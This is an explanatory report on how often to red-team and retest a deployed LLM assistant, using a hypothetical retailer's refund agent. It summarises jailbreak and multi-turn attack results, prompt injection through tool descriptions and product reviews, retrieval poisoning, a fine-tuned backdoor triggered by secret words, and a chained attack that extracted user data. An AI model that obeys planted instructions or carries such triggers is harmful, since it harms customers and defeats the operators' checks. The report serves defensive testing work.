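Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using older Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. In a smaller experiment that scored sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method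 was right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

The rule of three provides less information than this. After 900 clean prompts, it gives an upper limit of about 300 failures in 90,000 prompts, but no indication of where between zero and 300 the number is likely to fall. The forecast gives some indication, but it requires an extra assumption about how the worst cases grow. Like the rule, it also assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they did not study attackers who adapt, such as a fraudster who rewrites each message after a refusal.

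Later methods measure each prompt's probability better. Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered copy of the model and judged whole answers, whereas most of the earlier forecasts had relied on the probability of one fixed sentence. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead. Its method pauses while the model is writing its answers, uses the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are likely to become harmful, and devotes more of the sampling to those.

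These methods are least reliable for the rarest events, where the retailer would need them most. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that existing estimators can be systematically biased for such events or return an estimate of zero. An estimate of zero needs the same caution as any other clean result. Even without access to the model's internals, the retailer can still send each attack a hundred times and record how often it works.

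### Putting the claim in writing

A reader can check the retailer's conclusion only if the report gives the number of failures, the number of attempts and the unit the testers counted. Developers often leave some of this out. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and attempts behind a harm rate, and none that described how far the attempts depended on one another.

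Even that result, from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, is hard to use. The card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, which gives a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that can produce a harmful response. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate relevant to a user.

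The retailer should also decide what failure rate it will tolerate before it sees the results. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) did this when testing an automated evaluator that might report signals where there were none. The study set a tolerance of 20% in advance and found no false signals in 20 components. This gave an upper bound of 13.9%, which was within the tolerance, so the study could claim success. Counting the same results in smaller units gave no false signals in 54 and a bound of 5.4%. If the unit and tolerance had not been fixed beforehand, the researchers could have picked whichever figure sounded better. The study limits its claim to components like the ones it tested and does not describe the evaluator as free of false alarms.

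A test that finds nothing may still leave open whether the system is secure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems and illustrates it with an invented refund agent. One of its requirements is that nobody treat an unresolved claim as safe. The framework is new and, by its author's account, untested, but this requirement is sound and easy to adopt.

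The retailer's entry for refunds above £200 could read, "The refund code rejects them whatever the model does. We read the code and confirmed that no refund can bypass it." The entry for refunds outside the thirty-day rule could read, "We found no failures in 520 independent attempts by email on the staging copy. For attacks of this kind, the failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The same testers beat the old version in nine campaigns out of ten." The second claim passes if the retailer had decided beforehand that it could tolerate a 1% failure rate. If the limit was 0.1%, the entry should read "unresolved".

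## When to test a deployed system again

The claims in the retailer's report apply only to the version of the assistant that the testers attacked, so the retailer has to decide which changes require another test and how large that test should be.

### A new model version

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak to the questions, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's changed little, from 100% to 96%.

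A newer version can also be less secure. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two kinds of automated attack on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests and five judges for each. Attacks succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from one-shot persuasion, in which the attacker rewords the request once and gets no feedback. Its success rate was 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

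The size of that rise is uncertain because a newer attacking model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped both kinds of attack about equally, and the other kind rose much less. But one-shot persuasion depends on how well the attacker writes its only message, so a better writer might gain most there. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would show how much it contributed to the rise, but Franco has not done this.

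Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, avoided this problem by using one automated attacker on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attacker succeeded in 19.0% of its attacks on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. All three runs on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, though three runs per model are too few for statistical significance.

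Mitra also replayed each generation's attacks on the others, and the results show that a regression set can miss attacks that work on a new model. Attacks developed on other generations worked on Gemma 3 between 4.5% and 6.7% of the time, while a fresh search succeeded 33.7% of the time. A company that moved from Gemma 2, where 19.0% of attacks had worked, and tested Gemma 3 only with old attacks would have wrongly concluded that the new model was much safer.

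Newer models probably do resist known attacks better on average. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works more than 75% of the time in some area of misuse, in the latest Claude and GPT models it tested or in the versions before them. That result doesn't rule out smaller changes, such as a success rate going from 3% to 8%. The retailer also gets one particular version, which could be an exception like Gemma 3.

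A model swap can also remove a protection that nobody knew the system relied on. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) gives the example of an application that turns questions into database commands. If the current model refuses to write commands that delete data, the application's own check may appear to work even though it has never received one. The new model may write such commands, and the application would then depend on that check to stop them.

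### A different model under the same name

Suppliers can change a model without changing the name customers use to call it. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2025 that three infrastructure bugs had affected Claude Sonnet 4, even though customers' connection to the model had stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

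Customers can check for such changes themselves. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to a commercial service and a reference copy of the model. If the models are the same, the service's replies should resemble the reference replies as closely as the reference replies resemble one another. The researchers compared the texts position by position and calculated how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they observed. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 services selling access to Llama models differed from Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" answers differed statistically from the official model's.

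Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked for model changes by sending the prompt "x" every hour, asking for a single token in reply, and recording the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, so the researchers looked for shifts far outside the usual range. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies sell access to models) and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every fourteen months. None occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected models with open weights.

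The retailer can use either method to decide when to run a security test. Neither shows whether the system has become easier to attack, since a faster chip can also shift the token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues' method requires a supplier that reveals these probabilities, as did 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace. Gao and colleagues' method needs only text.

### Fine-tuning

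Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The retailer might do this with a thousand good replies from its help desk. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies for harm. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Adding 500 safety examples to the training data held GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

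Those models are old, but *SafeTune* (2026) cites replications across several families of open models. However, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can make measured safety better or worse, depending on the benchmark and the judge. For example, a model trained to answer only yes or no may write incoherent replies to a standard safety prompt, and a judge may score these as safe. The retailer should therefore test a fine-tuned assistant on refund requests, in the format it was trained to use.

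Testing afterwards is also a weak check on a contractor whom the retailer does not trust, because the contractor could train the model to misbehave only when a request includes a phrase the testers don't know. Qi and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless three particular words followed them. Its answers received the worst grade for 4.2% of the requests without those words, close to the original model's 1.8%, and for 63.3% of the requests with them.

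### Edited instructions

Editing a system prompt takes a minute and often escapes the review that a code change would get, but it can change how often a model gives harmful answers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst grade for harm on 5.5% of the 330 requests under the prompt used with Alpaca, and on 1.8% under a prompt telling it always to execute users' instructions. Someone reading the second prompt would probably have expected it to lead to more harm. Cartagena and Teixeira's results for GPT-5.2 also varied widely with the system prompt.

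*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) treats each of 100 system prompts on a single model as a separate variant and reports attacks on every one. The retailer can do the same on a smaller scale by numbering each version of its prompt and recording test results under that number.

Some edits to system prompts are unauthorised. Chauvin and colleagues note that the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. At the retailer, a program that compares the live prompt with the approved copy every hour would catch such a change without a test attack.

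### New tools and data sources

A new tool may let the assistant do more damage, and its description may contain hostile instructions. *MCPTox* (2025) planted instructions in tool descriptions on real servers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused less than 3% of the time. Attacks also failed for other reasons, so this does not mean that 97% succeeded. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) found that such attacks still worked when the agent also had harmless tools available.

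The risk from a data source depends mainly on who can write to it. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. For each question whose answer they wanted to corrupt, the attackers added five texts to a collection of millions, and they succeeded about 90% of the time. A large collection is therefore no protection. If the retailer lets its assistant read product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text into the model's input.

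New customer emails do not count as a new source, since the testers have already attacked the inbox. New files in an internal document store are harder to classify. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends checking each update of such a store for planted text and permission errors. A reviewer can find many of the permission errors by reading the access settings.

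### New attacks on an unchanged system

An assistant can also become less secure without changing, because attackers learn new methods. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, attacks composed with experts' help yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random combinations did on the same two susceptible models. If the random search had found no jailbreaks, that result would have become out of date as soon as someone published the experts' method.

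Suppliers also learn to block known attacks. Franco tried well-known disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, nearly 47,000 times on each of two models, and at most 0.17% of attempts succeeded. This complicates the common advice to pin a model, which means paying for a fixed version that the supplier promises not to change. Pinning prevents unexpected changes but also keeps out security fixes. A company that stayed on the March version of GPT-4 to avoid drift would have kept the version that answered 78% of the jailbreak prompts.

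### By calendar, by trigger or continuously

Testing on fixed dates is easy to budget for and audit. But if a change is equally likely on any day, an annual test will find its effects six months late on average, and a quarterly test about six weeks late. Testing in response to changes focuses effort where the risk has changed, but it works only if someone notices the change. For example, a newly published attack won't trigger a test unless someone reads about it.

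Continuous testing usually means that a program attacks the system every day or at every update. It can catch an unannounced change quickly, but it misses the same kinds of flaws every time it runs. It also raises false alarms. A daily test with a 1% chance of a false alarm would produce three or four a year.

Many of the people who argue for continuous testing also sell it. Gutić (2026), in *Why AI Security Testing Must Be Continuous (Not One-Time)*, published by the testing company Bright Security, argues that prompts, data, models and permissions keep changing after launch. The argument is sound, but the article offers no measurements, and much of what it calls continuous security is monitoring and blocking rather than testing. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* carries ASAPP's announcement of a new product that tests for more than 50 types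 of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate at each model update. The announcement gives no success rates.

ZDNet Korea reports that Jeon Jong-hong of the South Korean research institute ETRI, who has less to gain from retesting than vendors do, told a security conference that red teaming should continue throughout a system's life rather than happen once before release. The academic measurements of drift are better support for retesting, since they don't depend on vendors' articles.

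Those measurements also support the reply to the vendors that a stable, narrow system may need little retesting. Suppose a museum's assistant answers questions about opening hours from one page that only staff can edit. It has no tools and sees no personal data, and the museum has pinned the model with a supplier that keeps its promise not to change it, as OpenAI seems to have done on the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues watched. Daily attacks would mostly produce the same result, and the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer. A change alarm and a short yearly test would probably be enough. This reasoning does not apply to the retailer's assistant, which pays out money and reads strangers' emails.

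### A schedule for the retailer

The retailer can combine the three approaches. The numbers are again invented.

| Event | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Every day | Compares the live system prompt with the approved copy and runs a change alarm on the supplier's model |
| Edited instructions or filters | Runs the regression set: the 31 known attacks ten times each, and 100 honest requests |
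| New model version, fine-tuning, or an alarm | Runs the regression set, then has the automated attacker search afresh on both the old version and the new one |
| New tool, permission or data source | Reviews the code and permissions, then runs a full campaign with specialists |
| Newly published attack | Adapts it to refunds and customer records, tries it, and adds it to the set if it works |
| Every twelve months | Hires outside testers who have not seen the earlier attacks |

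Twelve months is a judgement, and a shop with larger refunds might choose six. The second and third rows are separate because Mitra found that old attacks can make a weaker model look stronger. *RADE* (2026) also recommends testing each update on both a persistent regression set and a fresh one.

*RADE* also proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes:

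*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g* is the outcome, such as paying a refund, declining it or passing the customer to a person. When the value is above zero, the retailer has a list of requests to look at. This is not a failure, because the new outcomes may be better. An overall score can hide these changes. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers had changed, some for the better.

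The retailer has to subtract the differences that appear even between runs of the same version. When Chen and colleagues ran the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each on an opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. Between the two versions, 27% differed. If the old assistant's outcomes differ between two runs on 8 of 200 requests, and differ from the new assistant's on 24, the update has probably changed something. The measure misses changes that leave the outcome the same, such as when the assistant still declines a refund but now adds another customer's address to its reply.

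Running the new attacks on the old version too keeps the comparison fair. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition. It warns against reading the smaller increase as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. The retailer should run its comparison before the supplier withdraws the old model.

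### Confirming a repair

After a fix, the testers first repeat the attack that prompted it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), software repair researchers did the same, running each original exploit ten times on the repaired program because some flaws appear only intermittently. They then ran the program's ordinary tests.

Whether ten repeats are enough depends on how often the attack used to work. If the hostile delivery note succeeded 30% of the time before the fix, there is only a 2.8% chance (0.7^10) of ten failures in a row if the fix had no effect. If it succeeded 5% of the time, that chance is 60%, and the testers would need 59 failures in a row to bring it below 5%. They should also read the log to see what stopped the attack. If the refund code rejected the payment for lack of a warehouse scan, the new check worked, but if the model declined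 to call the refund tool, the check wasn't tested.

Next, testers attack the repair itself, knowing how it works, and retest the objectives that it was not meant to affect. Franco's results suggest why this retesting is needed. Under one kind of attack, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.49% of child-safety requests, compared with 10.17% for Fable 5, but its resistance to persuasion appeared to collapse.

Finally, the testers check that honest customers still get their refunds, since an assistant that refuses more requests can look more secure. Franco found that Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the hostile prompts, and that this explained much of its apparent advantage under one type of attack. An update can also break functions unrelated to safety. The share of GPT-4's answers to a set of programming problems that ran as written fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June, mainly because the model had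 started adding formatting marks around its code.

Public lists of harmless requests are a poor substitute for a list the retailer writes itself. *ORFuzz* (2025) reports that people judged about 51% of the queries in one well-known list to be harmful, so a model might have been right to refuse them. The retailer can write 100 invented claims that its policy plainly allows, including some that mention fraud or a stolen parcel, and count how many the assistant pays.

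### What the rules require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Documents alone cannot meet that requirement. The article does not set how often developers must test, and it applies to the model's developer, so it does not require a shop that rents the model to run such tests on its own assistant.

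The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets more specific rules for financial firms. Firms that the authorities select must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, with testers imitating real attackers' methods on live production systems. The authorities can ask for these tests more or less often. All but the smallest firms must also test the systems behind their critical or important functions every year. The law lists penetration tests, questionnaires and source code reviews among the suitable yearly tests, so a firm may go some years without a simulated attack. A bank's AI assistant falls under these duties only if it supports a critical or important function.

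Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These audits will not necessarily include a penetration test each year, since auditors can do much of their work from records and interviews.

South Korea, by contrast, has planned to move from checking paperwork towards checking security in practice. In a spring 2026 talk reported by ZDNet Korea, Yoon Doo-sik, who runs a private company and sits on the security task force of the national AI strategy committee, said the government aimed to revise ISMS-P in the second quarter of 2026. ISMS-P is a checklist-based certificate for information security and data protection. The revised certificate would cover how companies find and manage weaknesses in the systems they expose to attackers. The plan concerned companies' IT in general, so a company could list every exposed server without ever testing how its chatbot responds to hostile messages.

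Older rules may require retesting for products that already need a regulator's approval. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model or document store can change a product's behaviour without a visible change to its code, and that a significant shift may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. The retailer sells coats, which don't need such approval, so its nearest equivalent is the payment card standard, whose penetration tests protect card data. If the assistant never handles card numbers, those tests may not cover it, and the retailer will have to set its own dates for retesting.

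## What repeated testing costs and what it misses

How often the retailer can retest its assistant depends partly on the cost of each round. Sending short attacks to a model is fairly cheap, but people have to read the results. Some weaknesses lie outside what the test covers, so running more attacks won't find them.

### A budget for one round

The figures in this budget are invented, and they are in dollars to match published prices. The testers divide the retailer's three objectives into 40 narrower ones, such as getting a refund paid to a stranger's card. They use five types of attack in three languages and make 25 attempts at each combination:

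40 × 5 × 3 × 25 = 15,000 conversations

The supplier's bill for 15,000 conversations is $1,500, at ten cents each. Someone also reads 5% of the transcripts, or 750, which takes 50 hours at four minutes each.

Ten cents looks about right for a short exchange. *AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58, using random combinations of known techniques. Of the 1,000 combinations tried, 63 were universal jailbreaks, which works out at about $3.65 per combination. The search began by testing each combination on 40 harmful requests, so one request cost roughly nine cents. The same calculation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 jailbreaks at $278 each, gives 12.5 cents. (Both figures are approximate, because later stages sent more requests and the published costs also correct for near-duplicate jailbreaks.)

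Reading the conversations costs more than running them if the reader's time is worth over $30 an hour. At $60 an hour, reading costs $3,000, twice the supplier's bill, and the whole round costs $4,500. A year of monthly rounds would take 180,000 conversations and 600 hours of reading, and cost $54,000.

The retailer can save more than half of that by testing mainly when something changes. Its regression set runs 31 attacks ten times each and adds 100 honest requests, for a total of only 410 conversations. Running this set twice a month and a full round four times a year takes about 70,000 conversations and 233 hours of reading, and costs about $21,000.

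People still need to read some of the conversations when scoring is automated. FAR.AI, which runs the leaderboard, checked its scorer against human labels on 600 replies and found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. At those rates, a round of 15,000 mostly failed attacks would produce about 345 false alarms, which would take 23 hours to read. If 40 conversations leaked a customer's details, the scorer would miss about nine of them, and a random 5% sample would have only a 37% chance of including any of the nine. The retailer should therefore spend most of its reading time on conversations in which the assistant opened another customer's record. Refunds need less reading because they appear in the ledger.

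The budget also leaves out preparation, which can cost far more than the attacks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens, so its twelve runs would have cost around $2,000. In that test, an AI attacked a network rather than people attacking an AI system, but a staging copy of the retailer's shop would also cost a lot to build and little to reuse. Reading would stop being the largest cost if each of the retailer's 15,000 attempts were a 15-hour run by an AI agent, because the supplier's bill would then be about $2.5 million.

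### How long a successful attack takes

The time experts need to break a system gives another estimate of how much work testing takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across a range of requests about biological misuse. On the later one, experts had to invent a new jailbreak, which took over seven hours, or about 40 times as long. A novice would probably need far longer.

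Results from two systems do not establish a trend for the whole industry. AISI chose one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse and still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Greater capability also explained little of the difference between models. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

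The leaderboard's July 2026 results are also uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. The $14,000 is a lower bound for a search with FAR.AI's tools and fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the model's replies might spend less. Between versions 4.3 and 4.5, Grok improved in only one of five areas, biological misuse, where the number of universal jailbreaks among expert-designed attacks fell from ten to zero.

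The retailer's refund policy is probably closer to the ten-minute end of this range. Suppliers have worked hardest to stop people from getting help with weapons and hacking, and none has trained a model to protect this shop's thirty-day rule.

#### Paying only for attacks that work

A bounty programme offers money to anyone who reports a successful attack. AISI mentions such programmes as one way for developers to learn which jailbreaks are spreading online. As a rough guide to cost, the prize money in Gray Swan's 2025 public contest came to less than ten cents per attempt and about $2.80 per policy violation. Those figures depended on almost 2,000 people being willing to compete for prizes, and many must have earned nothing.

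A private bounty might attract far fewer people. If nobody claims the reward, the retailer learns very little unless it knows how many people tried and for how long. The size of the reward also matters, because a fraudster who can get fifty refunds of £199 has little reason to sell the method for $500. The retailer should pay for new kinds of weakness rather than for each successful attack, or participants will submit many versions of the easiest one.

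In one exercise reviewed in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowdworkers and members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, while two developers reported six to seven months of testing before release. Dreadnode's agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. The term "red-teaming" therefore covers very different amounts of work. The full cost was not disclosed for any of the six exercises in the review, so it is hard for an outside group to know what a serious test would require.

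### How coverage multiplies

Every item added to the test multiplies with the others. The table applies the same invented prices to some additions the retailer might consider.

| Test | Conversations | Supplier's bill | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original round | 15,000 | $1,500 | 50 hours |
| With a fourth language | 20,000 | $2,000 | 67 hours |
| With a new tool that adds 8 objectives | 18,000 | $1,800 | 60 hours |
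| With the fourth language and the tool | 24,000 | $2,400 | 80 hours |

The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length because the model processes the whole conversation again each time it replies. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times as much text in a ten-turn conversation as in a single turn. Without a discount for repeated text, a conversation that costs ten cents for one turn could cost $5.50 for ten, and the 15,000 conversations would cost $82,500. They would also take much longer to read.

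Leaving out longer conversations saves money but can hide serious weaknesses. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked 15 models both with single messages and over several turns. The success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% over several turns against Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points against Gemini 3 Pro, but all three Amazon Nova models resisted the longer attacks better. Single-turn results therefore can't be scaled up to estimate multi-turn results. Settings also mattered, as Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with its reasoning mode on.

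The retailer can sometimes test a sample instead of every combination. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), members of the Microsoft team that attacks the company's AI products describe testing Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The final safety training had been in English only, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. If a small trial shows the same for the retailer's assistant, its testers could run all 5,000 English conversations and a fifth of those in each of the other two languages, 7,000 in total. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for languages with less training text.

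They also recommend leaving out attacks that a model cannot understand. A small model that can't decode disguised instructions is unlikely to obey them, so testing it with hundreds of them would waste money. That decision needs review when the supplier installs a larger model.

Even a large test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks. FAR.AI's 67 techniques could form more than 100 million combinations, and it ran 1,500 of them, less than 0.0015%. Which combinations it ran mattered more than the share it covered. Of the 500 that an experienced tester designed, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. Hiring a tester who knows which attacks tend to work may therefore be better value than doubling the number of attempts.

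#### Savings that hide rare failures

FAR.AI also saved money by testing in stages. It tried each combination on eight requests in each area of misuse, and continued only if at least four worked. For four models, this first stage took 240,000 conversations, compared with 2.16 million for the full set of 360 requests. A combination that works on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of being dropped at this stage, so the method is well suited to finding universal jailbreaks.

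A rule that drops any attack with fewer than four successes in eight tries would suit the retailer badly. An attack that produces an improper refund 5% of the time has about one chance in 3,000 of meeting that threshold, so the rule would almost always discard it, even though a fraudster would be happy with one success in twenty. The retailer can still use a short first stage, but it should continue testing any attack that succeeds once or comes close.

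#### What to put in a coverage table

Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports identify the important areas testers knew about but did not test. The table below, also invented, shows one way the retailer could do this.

| Part of the test | Tried | Not tried, with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 40, with 375 attempts at each | Theft of staff passwords, which belongs to a separate test |
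| Entry points | Chat, email text, delivery notes, gift messages | Photographs (no time) and courier updates (no permission) |
| Attack types | Five, with 25 attempts per language | Attacks combining two or more types (too many combinations) |
| Languages | English, Polish, Spanish | Welsh and Arabic (no reader available) |
| Conversation length | One to three turns | Longer conversations (cost) |
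| Settings | The live model with reasoning on | The faster setting used on busy days |
| Ordinary software | Refund code and order lookup | The program that opens email attachments |

The number of attempts belongs in the table because "Polish: tested" could mean one attempt or a thousand. Running 25 attempts at one combination with no failures would leave an upper bound of about 11% on its failure rate.

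The retailer can also use the right-hand column to decide what to test next. Photographs would be a good choice. Microsoft's team tested a model that usually refused direct text requests for illegal content but often complied when the same kind of instruction appeared on an image. Testing only text would have given a misleadingly good result.

Testing combinations one at a time can miss attacks that need several steps. In another Microsoft operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to learn about a product's internal functions. It then used planted instructions to get a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data. A grid that scored language attacks and planted instructions separately might have recorded only two minor findings.

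Some weaknesses have nothing to do with the model. The same team found an outdated video-processing component in an AI product that let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. Testing the model through conversation would not have revealed this, however often it was repeated. The retailer would find a similar fault by using conventional security testing and static review to check which software opens its email attachments.

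### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six public accounts of red teaming, including the tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. They argued that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, a precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They did not argue that red teaming is useless.

The exercises often had a goal as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Developers followed no common standard for reporting who tested a model, what they tried or what it cost, and only half of the accounts included examples of the harmful behaviour found. Readers often could not tell whether developers had reduced the risks they promised to reduce. All six exercises found problems, and none led the developer to withhold the model.

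The fact that no model was withheld is weaker evidence than it seems. A developer can respond to a finding by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with its Atlas agent, or by adding a filter or removing a tool, and then have good reason to release it. The six cases are also old, and Feffer and colleagues could examine only what companies had made public. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

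Their point about who has the power to act is more persuasive. A company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and outside testers usually can't enforce such a recommendation. The retailer could commission an excellent test and still ignore the results because its Christmas sale is about to start.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the related criticism that current red teaming focuses too narrowly on technical faults in models. It describes red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits the problem. At the retailer, such an exercise might start by asking why the assistant can issue refunds without a person's approval. Running thousands of attacks would not answer that question, though the results might prompt someone to ask it.

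#### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft's experience partly addresses this criticism. By October 2024, its team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage a failure could do in a particular product and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it, which makes the scope less vague. They also test whole systems, including ordinary software, and find that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones.

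They use an open-source tool called PyRIT to automate more of the testing, but people still choose the risks and design the attacks. Specialists still judge answers about subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity. Their experience supports making people's time the main item in the retailer's budget.

The paper also describes findings that led to changes. The team behind the video product updated the faulty component and isolated it from the network. Microsoft improved its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles.

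However, this is a company's account of its own work, and it leaves much of the criticism about reporting unanswered. It doesn't give the cost of the operations, the number of serious findings or the share that Microsoft fixed. Of its five case studies, only the one about the video product describes a repair. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes coordination between the teams important, so a retailer that copies it should name someone to fix each finding and set a date for checking the repair.

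### Another test or a tighter limit?

Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth, since they do not expect any system to become impossible to break. The retailer can do this by making attacks harder, reducing what attackers can gain or catching them sooner. Another round of testing directly helps only with making attacks harder.

Suppose the retailer has a budget of $4,500, enough for one full round. For $2,400, an engineer could spend 40 hours moving the thirty-day rule into the refund code, so that the code requires a warehouse scan before any payment. If 15 of the 40 objectives involve late or missing returns, the testers could replace most of the attacks on them with direct checks of the code. Each later round would need up to 5,625 fewer conversations and almost 19 fewer hours of reading, saving nearly $1,700. The savings would cover the cost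 of the change in the second round, and the change would also block attacks the testers hadn't thought of.

The rest of the money could pay for a daily limit on refunds to any one customer, since the existing £200 check does not limit the total. Microsoft's team tells designers to assume that a model reading untrusted text could produce any output, which is a good reason to put such limits first.

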